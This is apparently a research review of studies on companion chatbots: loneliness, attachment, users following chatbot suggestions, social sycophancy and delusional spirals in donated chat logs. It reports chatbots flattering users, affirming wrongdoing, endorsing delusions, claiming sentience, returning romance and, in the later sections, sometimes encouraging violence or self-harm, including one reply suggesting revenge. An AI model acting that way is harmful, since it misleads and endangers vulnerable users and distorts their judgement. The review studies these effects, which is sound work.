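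Emotional reinforcement probably does not explain the effect. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some people reported asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas during the ban. Zhao and colleagues think that a chatbot takes over small requests that would otherwise bring people into contact with each other, which would not require the chatbot to be warm.

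Their results also complicate the finding about heavy use. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but people who used it for more time each day did not. If long daily sessions were the main cause of loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained the most from a break.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, a five-week study from Microsoft, took the opposite approach by encouraging 89 people to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations and comparing them with 60 who used AI as usual. It found significant increases in people's attachment to AI. That is relevant to the second link, but becoming more attached to a chatbot doesn't by itself make someone lonelier.

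### People who already have a companion

Trials usually recruit people who have no particular relationship with the chatbot. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 people who already had an AI companion, then invited 110 of them to talk once a week for four weeks to a generic program called Study Bot. About three-quarters stayed to the end. Participants at first saw Study Bot quite differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge.

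Three conversations are few, and Study Bot had no carefully designed personality. This suggests that much of the relationship comes from the expectations and habits of talking that experienced users bring with them. Newcomers might take longer, but the study included none for comparison.

The largest study to combine a survey with real companion chats appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. An earlier version, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI, 237 of whom donated chat logs containing 464,687 messages. Only 11.8% of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Among those who donated logs, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship.

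People who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and the gap was wider among those who used it intensively or confided in it more. Across all users, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being, the opposite of the pattern among heavy users in the OpenAI–MIT trial. The purpose of use may therefore matter as much as the amount.

In human relationships, confiding in someone usually goes with better well-being. Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers suspect this differs with chatbots because a chatbot cannot share anything real in return or respond suitably to emotional subjects. A simpler explanation is that people confide more when they have more to be unhappy about. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also cannot show why people with fewer friends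 and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from the app.

The donors were also more likely than non-donors to be single, and they had used chatbots for longer, confided more and had lower well-being, according to the supplement to the published article, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. They could remove sensitive passages before sharing their logs. The logs are therefore good evidence of what some people talk about, but a poor guide to how common each topic is.

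*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. It found that people who had used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and confided in them more. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described them as some form of company rose from 173 to 217. The other 108 had stopped using them altogether.

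People who were more engaged with chatbots at the end of the year spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This link between chatbot use and well-being is very weak. People one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, alongside well-being, so unhappiness may have led people to stay at home rather than the reverse. In addition, 63% of the original participants did not return.

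Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed a larger and more general sample, over 2,000 adults in four countries, four times in a year. When people's social use of chatbots increased, their loneliness, measured by a single question about emotional isolation, tended to increase later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected.

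In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls it intuitive that lonely people turn to AI, and finds it more surprising that doing so may make them lonelier. Neither claim comes from an experiment, but the first has better support because the second depends on one survey question.

### Experiments in which companions reduced loneliness

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from Julian De Freitas, who also led the experiments on goodbyes. In *AI companions reduce loneliness* (2026), he and three co-authors report that a session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a longer experiment, a companion consistently reduced loneliness over a week. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas cautions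 that chatbots aimed at the loneliest groups, the elderly and young men, would need careful prompting and perhaps regulation.

These are real effects on people who felt lonely, and comparison with a human is a demanding test, though talking to a stranger in an experiment is less rewarding than seeing a good friend. An app could also relieve loneliness while using the tactics that De Freitas found at the end of conversations. Feeling heard gives people a good reason to come back, which an app can exploit.

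It is less clear whether the relief accumulates over time. The bibliography *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a bigger influence on their dealings with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which does not fit easily with the view that companions are addictive by nature.

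Metko, in the newsletter BrainPost, summarises a study in which AI seemed useful for an immediate lift in mood, but human relationships did more to reduce loneliness in the long term. The immediate lift still has value, since many lonely people have nobody to talk to when they need to.

For a few users the benefit may have been much greater. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 3% credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, and it probably missed people who had been harmed or had left the app. But the lawsuits have a similar weakness, so the students' accounts should be taken as seriously as the families'.

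### For whom, and for how long

The results suggest that companion chatbots mainly help adults who currently feel lonely, and for a period of minutes to a week. Trials lasting three or four weeks have found no clear change in loneliness or social health among adults in general who talk to a companion for about ten minutes a day.

Signs of harm appear mostly among people who choose to use chatbots heavily or use them mainly for companionship, over periods of up to a year. In the year-long studies, the associations are small or depend on the measure, and some probably arise because loneliness leads people to use chatbots. Unlike these studies, the deactivation experiment established a cause, but its participants used ChatGPT mostly for work and similar tasks.

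Nobody has randomly assigned lonely people to hours of daily chatbot companionship for several months. Such a trial would come closest to the situations described in the lawsuits, but it would be hard to justify ethically. The main studies here also recruited adults, so they provide little evidence about teenagers.

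## Whether users act on what chatbots suggest and endorse

The third step in a steering effect is that conversations with the chatbot influence what users choose to do. Small choices made inside a chat are easier to count than larger ones made outside it, such as whether to apologise to a friend.

### Following a suggestion inside the chat

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 825,000 exchanges (one user message and one reply each) donated by 300 ChatGPT users. The participants obtained their histories from OpenAI through their right of access under European data-protection law. They had been active for almost two years on average, and wrote much of this material before anyone asked them to share it.

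ChatGPT often ends a reply with an offer or a question, such as whether the user would like a shopping list to go with a recipe. The researchers had GPT-4o compare these endings with the user's next message. They counted a suggestion as followed if the user accepted the offer or gave the information ChatGPT had asked for.

Users followed a suggestion from ChatGPT in 18.3% of exchanges and did not follow one in 24.6%. ChatGPT made no suggestion in the remaining 57.1%. When it made one, users followed it about 43% of the time. Users followed at least one suggestion in about 11% of conversations before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 and in almost 50% afterwards.

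That rise doesn't show that people became easier to lead. ChatGPT made more suggestions after the release, and longer conversations offer more chances to follow one. If every exchange had an independent 18.3% chance of containing a followed suggestion, 45% of three-exchange conversations and 70% of six-exchange conversations would contain at least one. Conversations with suggestions got longer after GPT-4o arrived. Karnam and colleagues think that successful suggestions prolong a conversation, but longer conversations would also contain more of them by chance.

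Users followed at least one suggestion in 42.3% of conversations in which they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 34.4% when they used it as an assistant and 25.3% when they used it as an adviser. The subject matter might explain this gap. Role-play made up 43% of companion conversations, and a user who answers a character's question to keep a story going counts as following a suggestion under this definition. Conversation length probably doesn't explain the gap, because companion conversations were at first shorter than the others and only caught up by mid-2025.

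The percentages are also rough, since GPT-4o labelled only 75% of a test sample correctly. More importantly, users who accept an offered next question don't necessarily act on the answer. Someone who says yes to a shopping list, for example, may never go shopping. The results are good evidence of conversational steering, but they don't show that it changes what users believe or do afterwards.

### Persuasion without affection

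Researchers had already shown that a chatbot could influence a simple choice. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people chose between two products after talking to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. The assistant asked about their preferences and subtly promoted one of them, under instructions not to lie. The researchers estimated that 36% of participants would have made the opposite choice if the assistant had promoted the other product.

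About 39% of participants didn't notice that the assistant was trying to influence them. The effect was weaker among those who noticed, but still clear. The purchase was hypothetical, and participants chose immediately after the chat. The assistant tailored its arguments to what the participant had just said, as a salesperson would, and the experiment did not test emotional reinforcement. It is now mainly of historical interest, as an early demonstration of persuasion in general.

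The best evidence on whether people act on chatbots' advice in everyday life comes from the AI Security Institute. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people, chosen to represent the UK population. Of those who discussed a personal matter such as their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* adds that the researchers asked them two weeks after the conversation, and that 60% said they had followed advice even when the problem was severe and the recommendation high-stakes.

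The 75% rate is high, but it is based on participants' own accounts and doesn't show how many would have done the same thing anyway. For example, a man who already plans to see a doctor about his knee might ask GPT-4o what to do, be told to see a doctor, and truthfully report that he followed its advice. Although the trial was randomised, the 75% is a share of the people who received advice, not a difference between two groups.

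Following the advice did not improve people's well-being, according to the paper. The study makes the third link plausible, since many people evidently act on a chatbot's suggestions. But a 20-minute consultation about a problem needn't involve affection or flattery, so this too is evidence about advice in general.

Chatbots can also change what users think is right, even when users don't see them as friends or especially trust them. Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but chatbots persuaded them just as much about everyday moral dilemmas.

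### Flattering advice about a quarrel

A set of experiments at Stanford University dealt more directly with emotional reinforcement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms the person instead of agreeing with a factual claim. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts the statement but flatters the user.

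The team first tested 11 language models, partly on posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The Decoder reports that the most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

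The team chose 2,000 posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the author in 51% of them. But the models had to give one of two verdicts, and choosing at random would also have sided with the author half the time. Open-ended requests for advice provide better evidence, because there the models endorsed what people had done or planned to do much more often than human advisers did. The tests ran from March to August 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the models.

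Three experiments then measured how flattery affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that said they were in the right or in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. These conflicts were fairly minor, such as leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that would approve or disapprove.

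Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to make amends by apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing their own behaviour. The table gives the estimated effect of the approving replies compared with the disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
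| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real disputes, perhaps because people know much more about their own quarrels than about one they have just read. The change was still sizeable, at half a point on a seven-point scale after eight messages. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Writing a letter is closer to acting than giving a rating is, but writing one for an experiment is much easier than facing the other person.

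People preferred the approving chatbot. In the live chats, they rated its competence 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The same replies also made them less inclined to make amends. The researchers measured both intentions, to return and to make amends, by asking people right after the conversation.

A larger problem is that the live chats compared two opposing chatbots without a neutral one. According to the team's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as the reverse. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the difference in results comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge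 this and say that people often took neutral replies as approval, which suggests that a neutral version is hard to build.

### Agreement matters more than tone

In Kirk's month-long trial, the warmer chatbots were also more sycophantic, so the effects of warmth and agreement can't be separated. Cheng's first experiment varied the two independently by giving participants an approving or disapproving reply, written in the voice of either a close friend or a neutral speaker. Agreement changed people's judgements, but the friendly voice made no detectable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. One friendly paragraph conveys far less warmth than a month of conversations, but the result suggests that a company could make a chatbot sound less warm without making its advice any less one-sided.

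Labelling the reply as human or AI made no difference to those judgements either, although people trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it. The effect was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective. Approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider their point of view. This omission may explain some of the effect, since a user who never hears why a flatmate was upset has less reason to apologise.

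A sycophantic chatbot that seems objective can also mislead someone who reasons sensibly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to say yes to either question. Its answer is no evidence if it would say yes either way, but a user who doesn't realise this will treat the answer as confirmation.

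Repeated agreement from a chatbot can quickly make a user overconfident. In a hypothetical example, a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her friend deliberately insulted her. She believes the chatbot would agree with her 80% of the time if she were right and 30% of the time if she were wrong. Its agreement multiplies her odds by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, which raises her confidence to 73%. If she asks twice more in different words, the chatbot agrees each time, and she treats each answer as independent, she reaches 95%. But the chatbot would have agreed whether she was right or wrong, so she should still be at 50%.

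In this example, her confidence grows without her enjoying the conversation. Pleasure could still give her a reason to ask a second and third time. Reward would then work through the first link, while her belief grew from bad evidence.

Experiments on politics fit this account. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press, participants first recorded their position on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were of it. Sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and made them overconfident. According to PsyPost, the chatbots also inflated people's sense of being better than average.

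PsyPost also reports that validation accounted for people's enjoyment of the chatbots, which is what this report means by emotional reinforcement. This doesn't show that validation also changed their political attitudes. A chatbot that agrees with someone about gun control will usually give arguments for that side too, so part of the change may be ordinary persuasion.

These experiments measured the effects of brief conversations, but a steering effect has to last. Evidence on longer exposure is only beginning to appear. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised chatbots, cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which repeated exposure to sycophantic advice affected people's satisfaction with their social lives.

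One possible remedy is to tell the model to start its answer with the words "wait a minute". Stanford (2026) reports that Cheng's team made a model more critical with just this instruction. Users may not accept such a chatbot, though, since they clearly preferred the flattering one.

### Handing over judgements and messages

Records of ordinary use can show what people do when no experimenter has chosen the topic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, from one week in December 2025. The researchers, several of whom work for Anthropic, looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't their own, or with actions that went against their values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly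 values or what happened next.

To protect privacy, another Claude model read the conversations and rated each on a scale from none to severe. In severe cases, the chatbot confirmed a delusion or invented facts, or the user let it make moral judgements or decisions in many areas of life. Anthropic published approximate rates.

| What was at risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
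| The user's own value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| The user's own actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Users handed over value judgements in about 0.5% of conversations and decisions or actions in about 0.9%, counting both moderate and severe cases. These averages include many conversations about programming and office work. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind.

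The ratings are less precise than they look in the table. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts it as agreement when one rates a case moderate and the other rates it severe. The figures also cover only Claude. A companion app could have much higher rates, because it attracts different people for different purposes.

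When users left value judgements to Claude, they typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was being manipulative. Claude then called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or told the user to leave the relationship. When users left actions to Claude, they most often had it write messages. In one group of conversations, Claude scripted romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. Users sent the messages with few changes and came back for the next one.

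Users mostly led these conversations. They asked Claude for verdicts and scripts, and seldom objected to what it gave them. Karnam's team, by contrast, counted cases in which ChatGPT proposed the next step. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy would help but wouldn't be enough, because a chatbot can write a blunt, unflattering message that the user still shouldn't send.

The researchers also looked for signs that actual harm had occurred, and found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and had taken actions out of line with their own values in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot.

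Users expressed regret mostly after sending messages that Claude had written or coached them to write to partners, former partners and relatives. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", though these may not be anyone's exact words, because the software that summarised the conversations gave illustrative phrases. Some of the messages led to rejection or a worse quarrel. People who had adopted false beliefs, by contrast, mostly kept believing them, even after ending relationships or losing money as a result.

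In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average in conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted someone else's, but above average in those with signs that users had adopted a false belief.

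A company that trains on such ratings could therefore learn about a badly judged message if the sender comes back to complain, but users who were misled and are still content would not alert it to the problem. People choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Even so, the results fit what OpenAI learned about thumbs-up clicks from GPT-4o.

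Sharma's team also tested a model of the kind that Anthropic uses to score replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a judgement or decision, generated up to 32 replies to each, and had the scoring model pick the best. Claude took over the judgement or decision about as often in the replies the model picked as in replies picked at random. The scoring model didn't favour such replies, as users appeared to, but selecting by its scores did little to reduce them.

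The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. Newer versions of Claude may have behaved differently, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

Anthropic found severe attachment, such as not knowing who one is without the chatbot, in about 1 in 1,200 conversations. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of real effects were more common when attachment was stronger. This connects the second link with the third in ordinary use, but only as a correlation. Lonely or distressed people may be more likely both to grow attached and to act on bad advice. Treating Claude as an authority, which needn't involve affection, was associated with these signs about as strongly.

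The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether a user who sent one scripted message had been confiding in Claude for months or was using it for the first time.

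## The chat logs of nineteen people who reported harm

Sharma's team could not follow a person from one conversation to the next, which requires long chat histories. Some of the fullest histories that researchers have obtained come from people who reported harm from using a chatbot. Their logs contain delusional spirals, which are long exchanges in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together. A delusion is a belief that persists despite contrary evidence, so it matters whether the chatbot helped entrench the belief or only went along with it.

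### How a belief could grow between two speakers

*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. A user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot, inclined by its training to agree, endorses it in a confident, sympathetic tone. The user takes this as confirmation from someone else and restates the suspicion more firmly. Because the chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, its next reply builds on the firmer version.

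The user contributes to this loop too. People give more weight to evidence that fits what they already believe, and they favour comforting conclusions. Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for people with certain mental health conditions. For example, someone with psychosis may draw a confident conclusion from very little evidence. Someone with social anxiety may prefer a companion that can't reject them, and so have fewer conversations with other people that would test the belief.

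In this theory, emotional reinforcement matters because people are less sceptical of a companion they feel close to. The evidence that closeness has this effect is thin. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment with general-knowledge questions in which people's answers shifted more when they thought the chatbot was intelligent, while thinking it was conscious was a weaker predictor. Users may therefore defer to a chatbot as much because it seems knowledgeable as because they feel close to it.

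To test the loop, the researchers simulated 300 conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with a set level of paranoia, and another played the chatbot in one of six styles, from encouraging paranoia to asking open questions. Every conversation began much as Anna's did, with a user whose team had gone to lunch without them. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

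Paranoia in a user's message predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next one (coefficient 0.450), and paranoia in the chatbot's messages predicted paranoia in the user's (0.374). The analysis controlled for the pairing of user and chatbot, the point in the conversation and each speaker's previous level of paranoia.

The result for the chatbot is more convincing than the result for the user, because the "user" was the same language model with different instructions. Language models tend to continue in the tone of the preceding text, whichever role they play. The simulated user also had no family or friends to ask for a second opinion. Dohnány and colleagues accept that the simulations provide little evidence about human thinking, and describe much of their proposal as speculative.

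### A rational user with a flattering partner

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a user can spiral without being careless or unwell. Its imaginary user applies the rules of probability perfectly, like the woman in the earlier example who asked a chatbot whether her friend had insulted her.

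The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out thinking each is 50% likely. In each round she voices one of the two opinions, chosen at random in proportion to how strongly she believes it. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, making something up if necessary.

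If the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, each fact it reports multiplies her odds on the answer that fact supports by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If she starts at even odds and hears twelve more facts for the false answer than for the true one, her odds on the false answer rise to about 130 to 1, which is over 99% certainty. As she grows surer of an answer, she voices it more often, and the chatbot gives her more support for it.

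Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when the chatbot flattered the user in only 10% of its replies, and it happened in half of all conversations when the chatbot flattered her in every reply. In the other half, she became just as sure of the truth, for equally bad reasons. A chatbot that made up facts at random misled her less often than one that made them up to please her.

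The team then tried two remedies. The first, stopping the chatbot from lying, helped, but a truthful chatbot can still flatter by choosing which fact to report. When the user voices the false opinion, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. A user who is already almost sure of the falsehood will get more support than contradiction from a truthful chatbot that flatters her in more than about 42% of its replies. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate of 50–70% for the rate of flattery in leading models.

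The second remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might flatter her, and to let her estimate how often from its replies. Spirals became much rarer but didn't disappear. The warning worked best against the chatbots that flattered most, because their flattery was easiest to detect. When the team combined the two remedies, a chatbot that flattered using only true statements misled the warned user more often than one that lied, probably because selected truths are harder to spot.

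If a warned user's starting assumptions about the chatbot are right on average, and she begins 50% sure of a falsehood, probability theory caps her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of it at 1 in 99. Even a risk that small could affect many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users. Real people also don't always act on their suspicions. According to Chandra and colleagues, Allan Brooks, who is suing OpenAI, came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but continued to spiral.

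The user in this model hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, whereas most people also have relatives, doctors and newspapers. The model also leaves out feelings, though a real person might keep talking because the praise is pleasant.

### Who gave their logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many belonged to a support group run by the Human Line Project, a nonprofit, and others had appeared in news stories. According to one count that the project's founder, Etienne Brisson, gave to Futurism's *Crunching Numbers*, people have submitted 350 cases to the group.

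One of the 19 died by suicide. Others spent weeks in a delusion that badly damaged their relationships and careers. Nine developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and AI sentience was a main theme in nine logs. One person decided to notify space agencies about a supposed way of seeing into the future. Another wrote a screenplay with the chatbot, asked it to play a recurring character and fell in love with the character.

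Several of these stories began with ordinary tasks. One person started by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral. They found that the interviewees' chatbot use had often moved from practical tasks to emotional support and role-play.

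The logs are uneven. One person contributed 31% of all the messages, and two people together contributed nearly half. The longest conversation had 5,067 messages, while the median had 14. Of the messages where the team could identify the chatbot, 81% came from chats with GPT-4o and about 12% from chats with GPT-5. Only four people gave their age and sex.

### The 28 codes and their accuracy

Moore and colleagues defined 28 codes for things a message could do, covering flattery, affection, delusional content, the user's mental health and talk of harm. A language model then applied the codes to every message. The table gives the average of the participants' individual rates, so that the most talkative people don't dominate.

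| What the message did | Chatbots' messages | Users' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | Not coded |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | Not coded |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 15.5% |
| Claimed or implied that the chatbot was sentient | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Expressed friendship or partnership | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 5.8% |

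Over 70% of the chatbots' messages contained at least one form of flattery. The chatbots often rephrased what the user had said, extended it a little, and added that it was unique and had huge implications. The flattery category also includes accurate summaries and ordinary encouragement, so not everything in it is sinister.

The study's summary also reports that more than 45% of all messages showed "signs of delusions". This broad category includes messages in which the chatbot overstated its abilities and messages with mystical themes, so the rows for endorsed delusions better measure how often someone appeared to state a false belief as true.

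To check the labels, the team took 20 messages for each code and had three people judge each message. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.61 among the people and 0.57 between the language model and the people's majority judgment.

The language model missed few cases, but people confirmed only 183 of the 299 labels it had applied in the test (61%). They confirmed most of its labels for chatbots' claims of sentience (13 of 14) and romantic messages (11 of 12), but few for grand significance (4 of 13), a category on which the human judges also disagreed with one another. The chatbots may therefore have attributed grand significance to people much less often than 37.5% of the time. The figures on sentience and romance are more reliable, though each check covered only 20 messages.

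### Affection and the length of conversations

All 19 people expressed friendship or romantic interest towards a chatbot, and 15 of them sent at least five romantic messages. In 18 of the logs, the chatbot repeatedly claimed or implied that it was sentient.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was more likely to do the same within the next three messages. The published figure is "7.4x more likely", but this must be a ratio of odds. By the team's method, the chance that the chatbot would express romantic interest in any three messages was already about 52%, and 7.4 times that would exceed 100%. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises the chance to about 89%. The odds that the chatbot would claim to be sentient rose by a factor of 3.9.

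These figures fit the idea that chatbots return affection and often present themselves as able to feel it. They don't show that one message prompted the other, because romantic messages come in clusters. Two people acting out a love scene will both write them, no matter who started it.

Romantic messages were also associated with longer conversations. Moore and colleagues compared messages at the same relative position in a conversation, such as halfway through, and counted how many messages followed. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side than after other messages. It was over 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient.

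The comparison shows mainly that romance and talk of sentience occur in long conversations. Whatever it contains, a message halfway through a 20-message conversation has ten messages after it, and one halfway through a 2,000-message conversation has a thousand. The affection may have kept people talking, or people may have needed a long conversation to reach that point. De Freitas's experiments on goodbyes, which assigned replies at random, are better evidence that a chatbot's words can keep someone talking longer.

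In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the user would endorse a delusion were only 0.4 times their usual level. Moore and colleagues noticed that some people treated the chatbot as a partner in discovery and believed they had found fantastic technologies with it, while others fell in love with it and took part in romantic role-play. Both groups had a warm relationship with the chatbot, but praise for a supposed discovery may have reinforced delusions more than declarations of love did.

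### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two researchers read every user message that the language model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence towards others. The table shows how often the chatbot gave each type of response at least once in the next three messages.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal or self-harm thoughts | After violent thoughts |
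|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The first version of the paper contradicted itself about how often chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence. Its main text put the rate at 17%, while a figure put it at 33.3% and showed chatbots discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases. The team's later summary, which accompanies the conference version, uses the numbers from the figure. The main text almost certainly gave the discouragement rate by mistake. Allowing for a small statistical adjustment in the percentages, chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence after about 28 of the 82 messages and discouraged it after about 14.

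Even the corrected 33.3% is uncertain, because the researchers checked the users' messages by hand but relied on the language model to label the chatbots' replies. When people reviewed a small sample of replies labelled as facilitating violence, they agreed with three out of ten. That sample came from the logs as a whole, and the labels may be more accurate straight after a violent message, but the true rate could be well below a third. Only two people sent five or more of the violent messages, and three sent five or more of the suicidal ones. Moore told Futurism that such exchanges were "edge cases" in the sample, though "obviously concerning".

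One user thought that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

Many participants had more than one crisis. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that giving someone a helpline number may not be enough, and suggest that trained people could join the chat instead. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times is another reason to doubt that referrals are enough.

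### Four pathways of influence

Counting messages doesn't reveal who led whom. For that, much of the same team modelled the order of the messages. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, reduced each message to a single yes or no: did it endorse a delusion? Users did so in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. A delusional message could then affect later ones in four ways:

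- from user to chatbot, which the team calls mirroring
- from chatbot to user, or reinforcement
- from the user to the same user's later messages, or entrenchment
- from the chatbot to its own later messages, or self-consistency

In the statistical model, each delusional message gives a push, or impulse, to the messages that follow. The push then decays by a constant proportion with every turn of the speaker it acts on. Its size *n* turns later is

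*β* × e^(−*λn*)

where *β* sets the strength and *λ* the speed of decay. The half-life, the number of turns in which a push loses half its force, is 0.693 / *λ*.

For the user's influence on the chatbot, *β* is 5.68 and the decay rate *λ* is 1.51. For the chatbot's influence on the user, they are 1.25 and 0.86. The user's *β* is more than four times the chatbot's, but the first reply already includes one step of decay, which reduces the user's influence to 5.68 × e^(−1.51), or 1.25, and the chatbot's to 1.25 × e^(−0.86), or 0.53.

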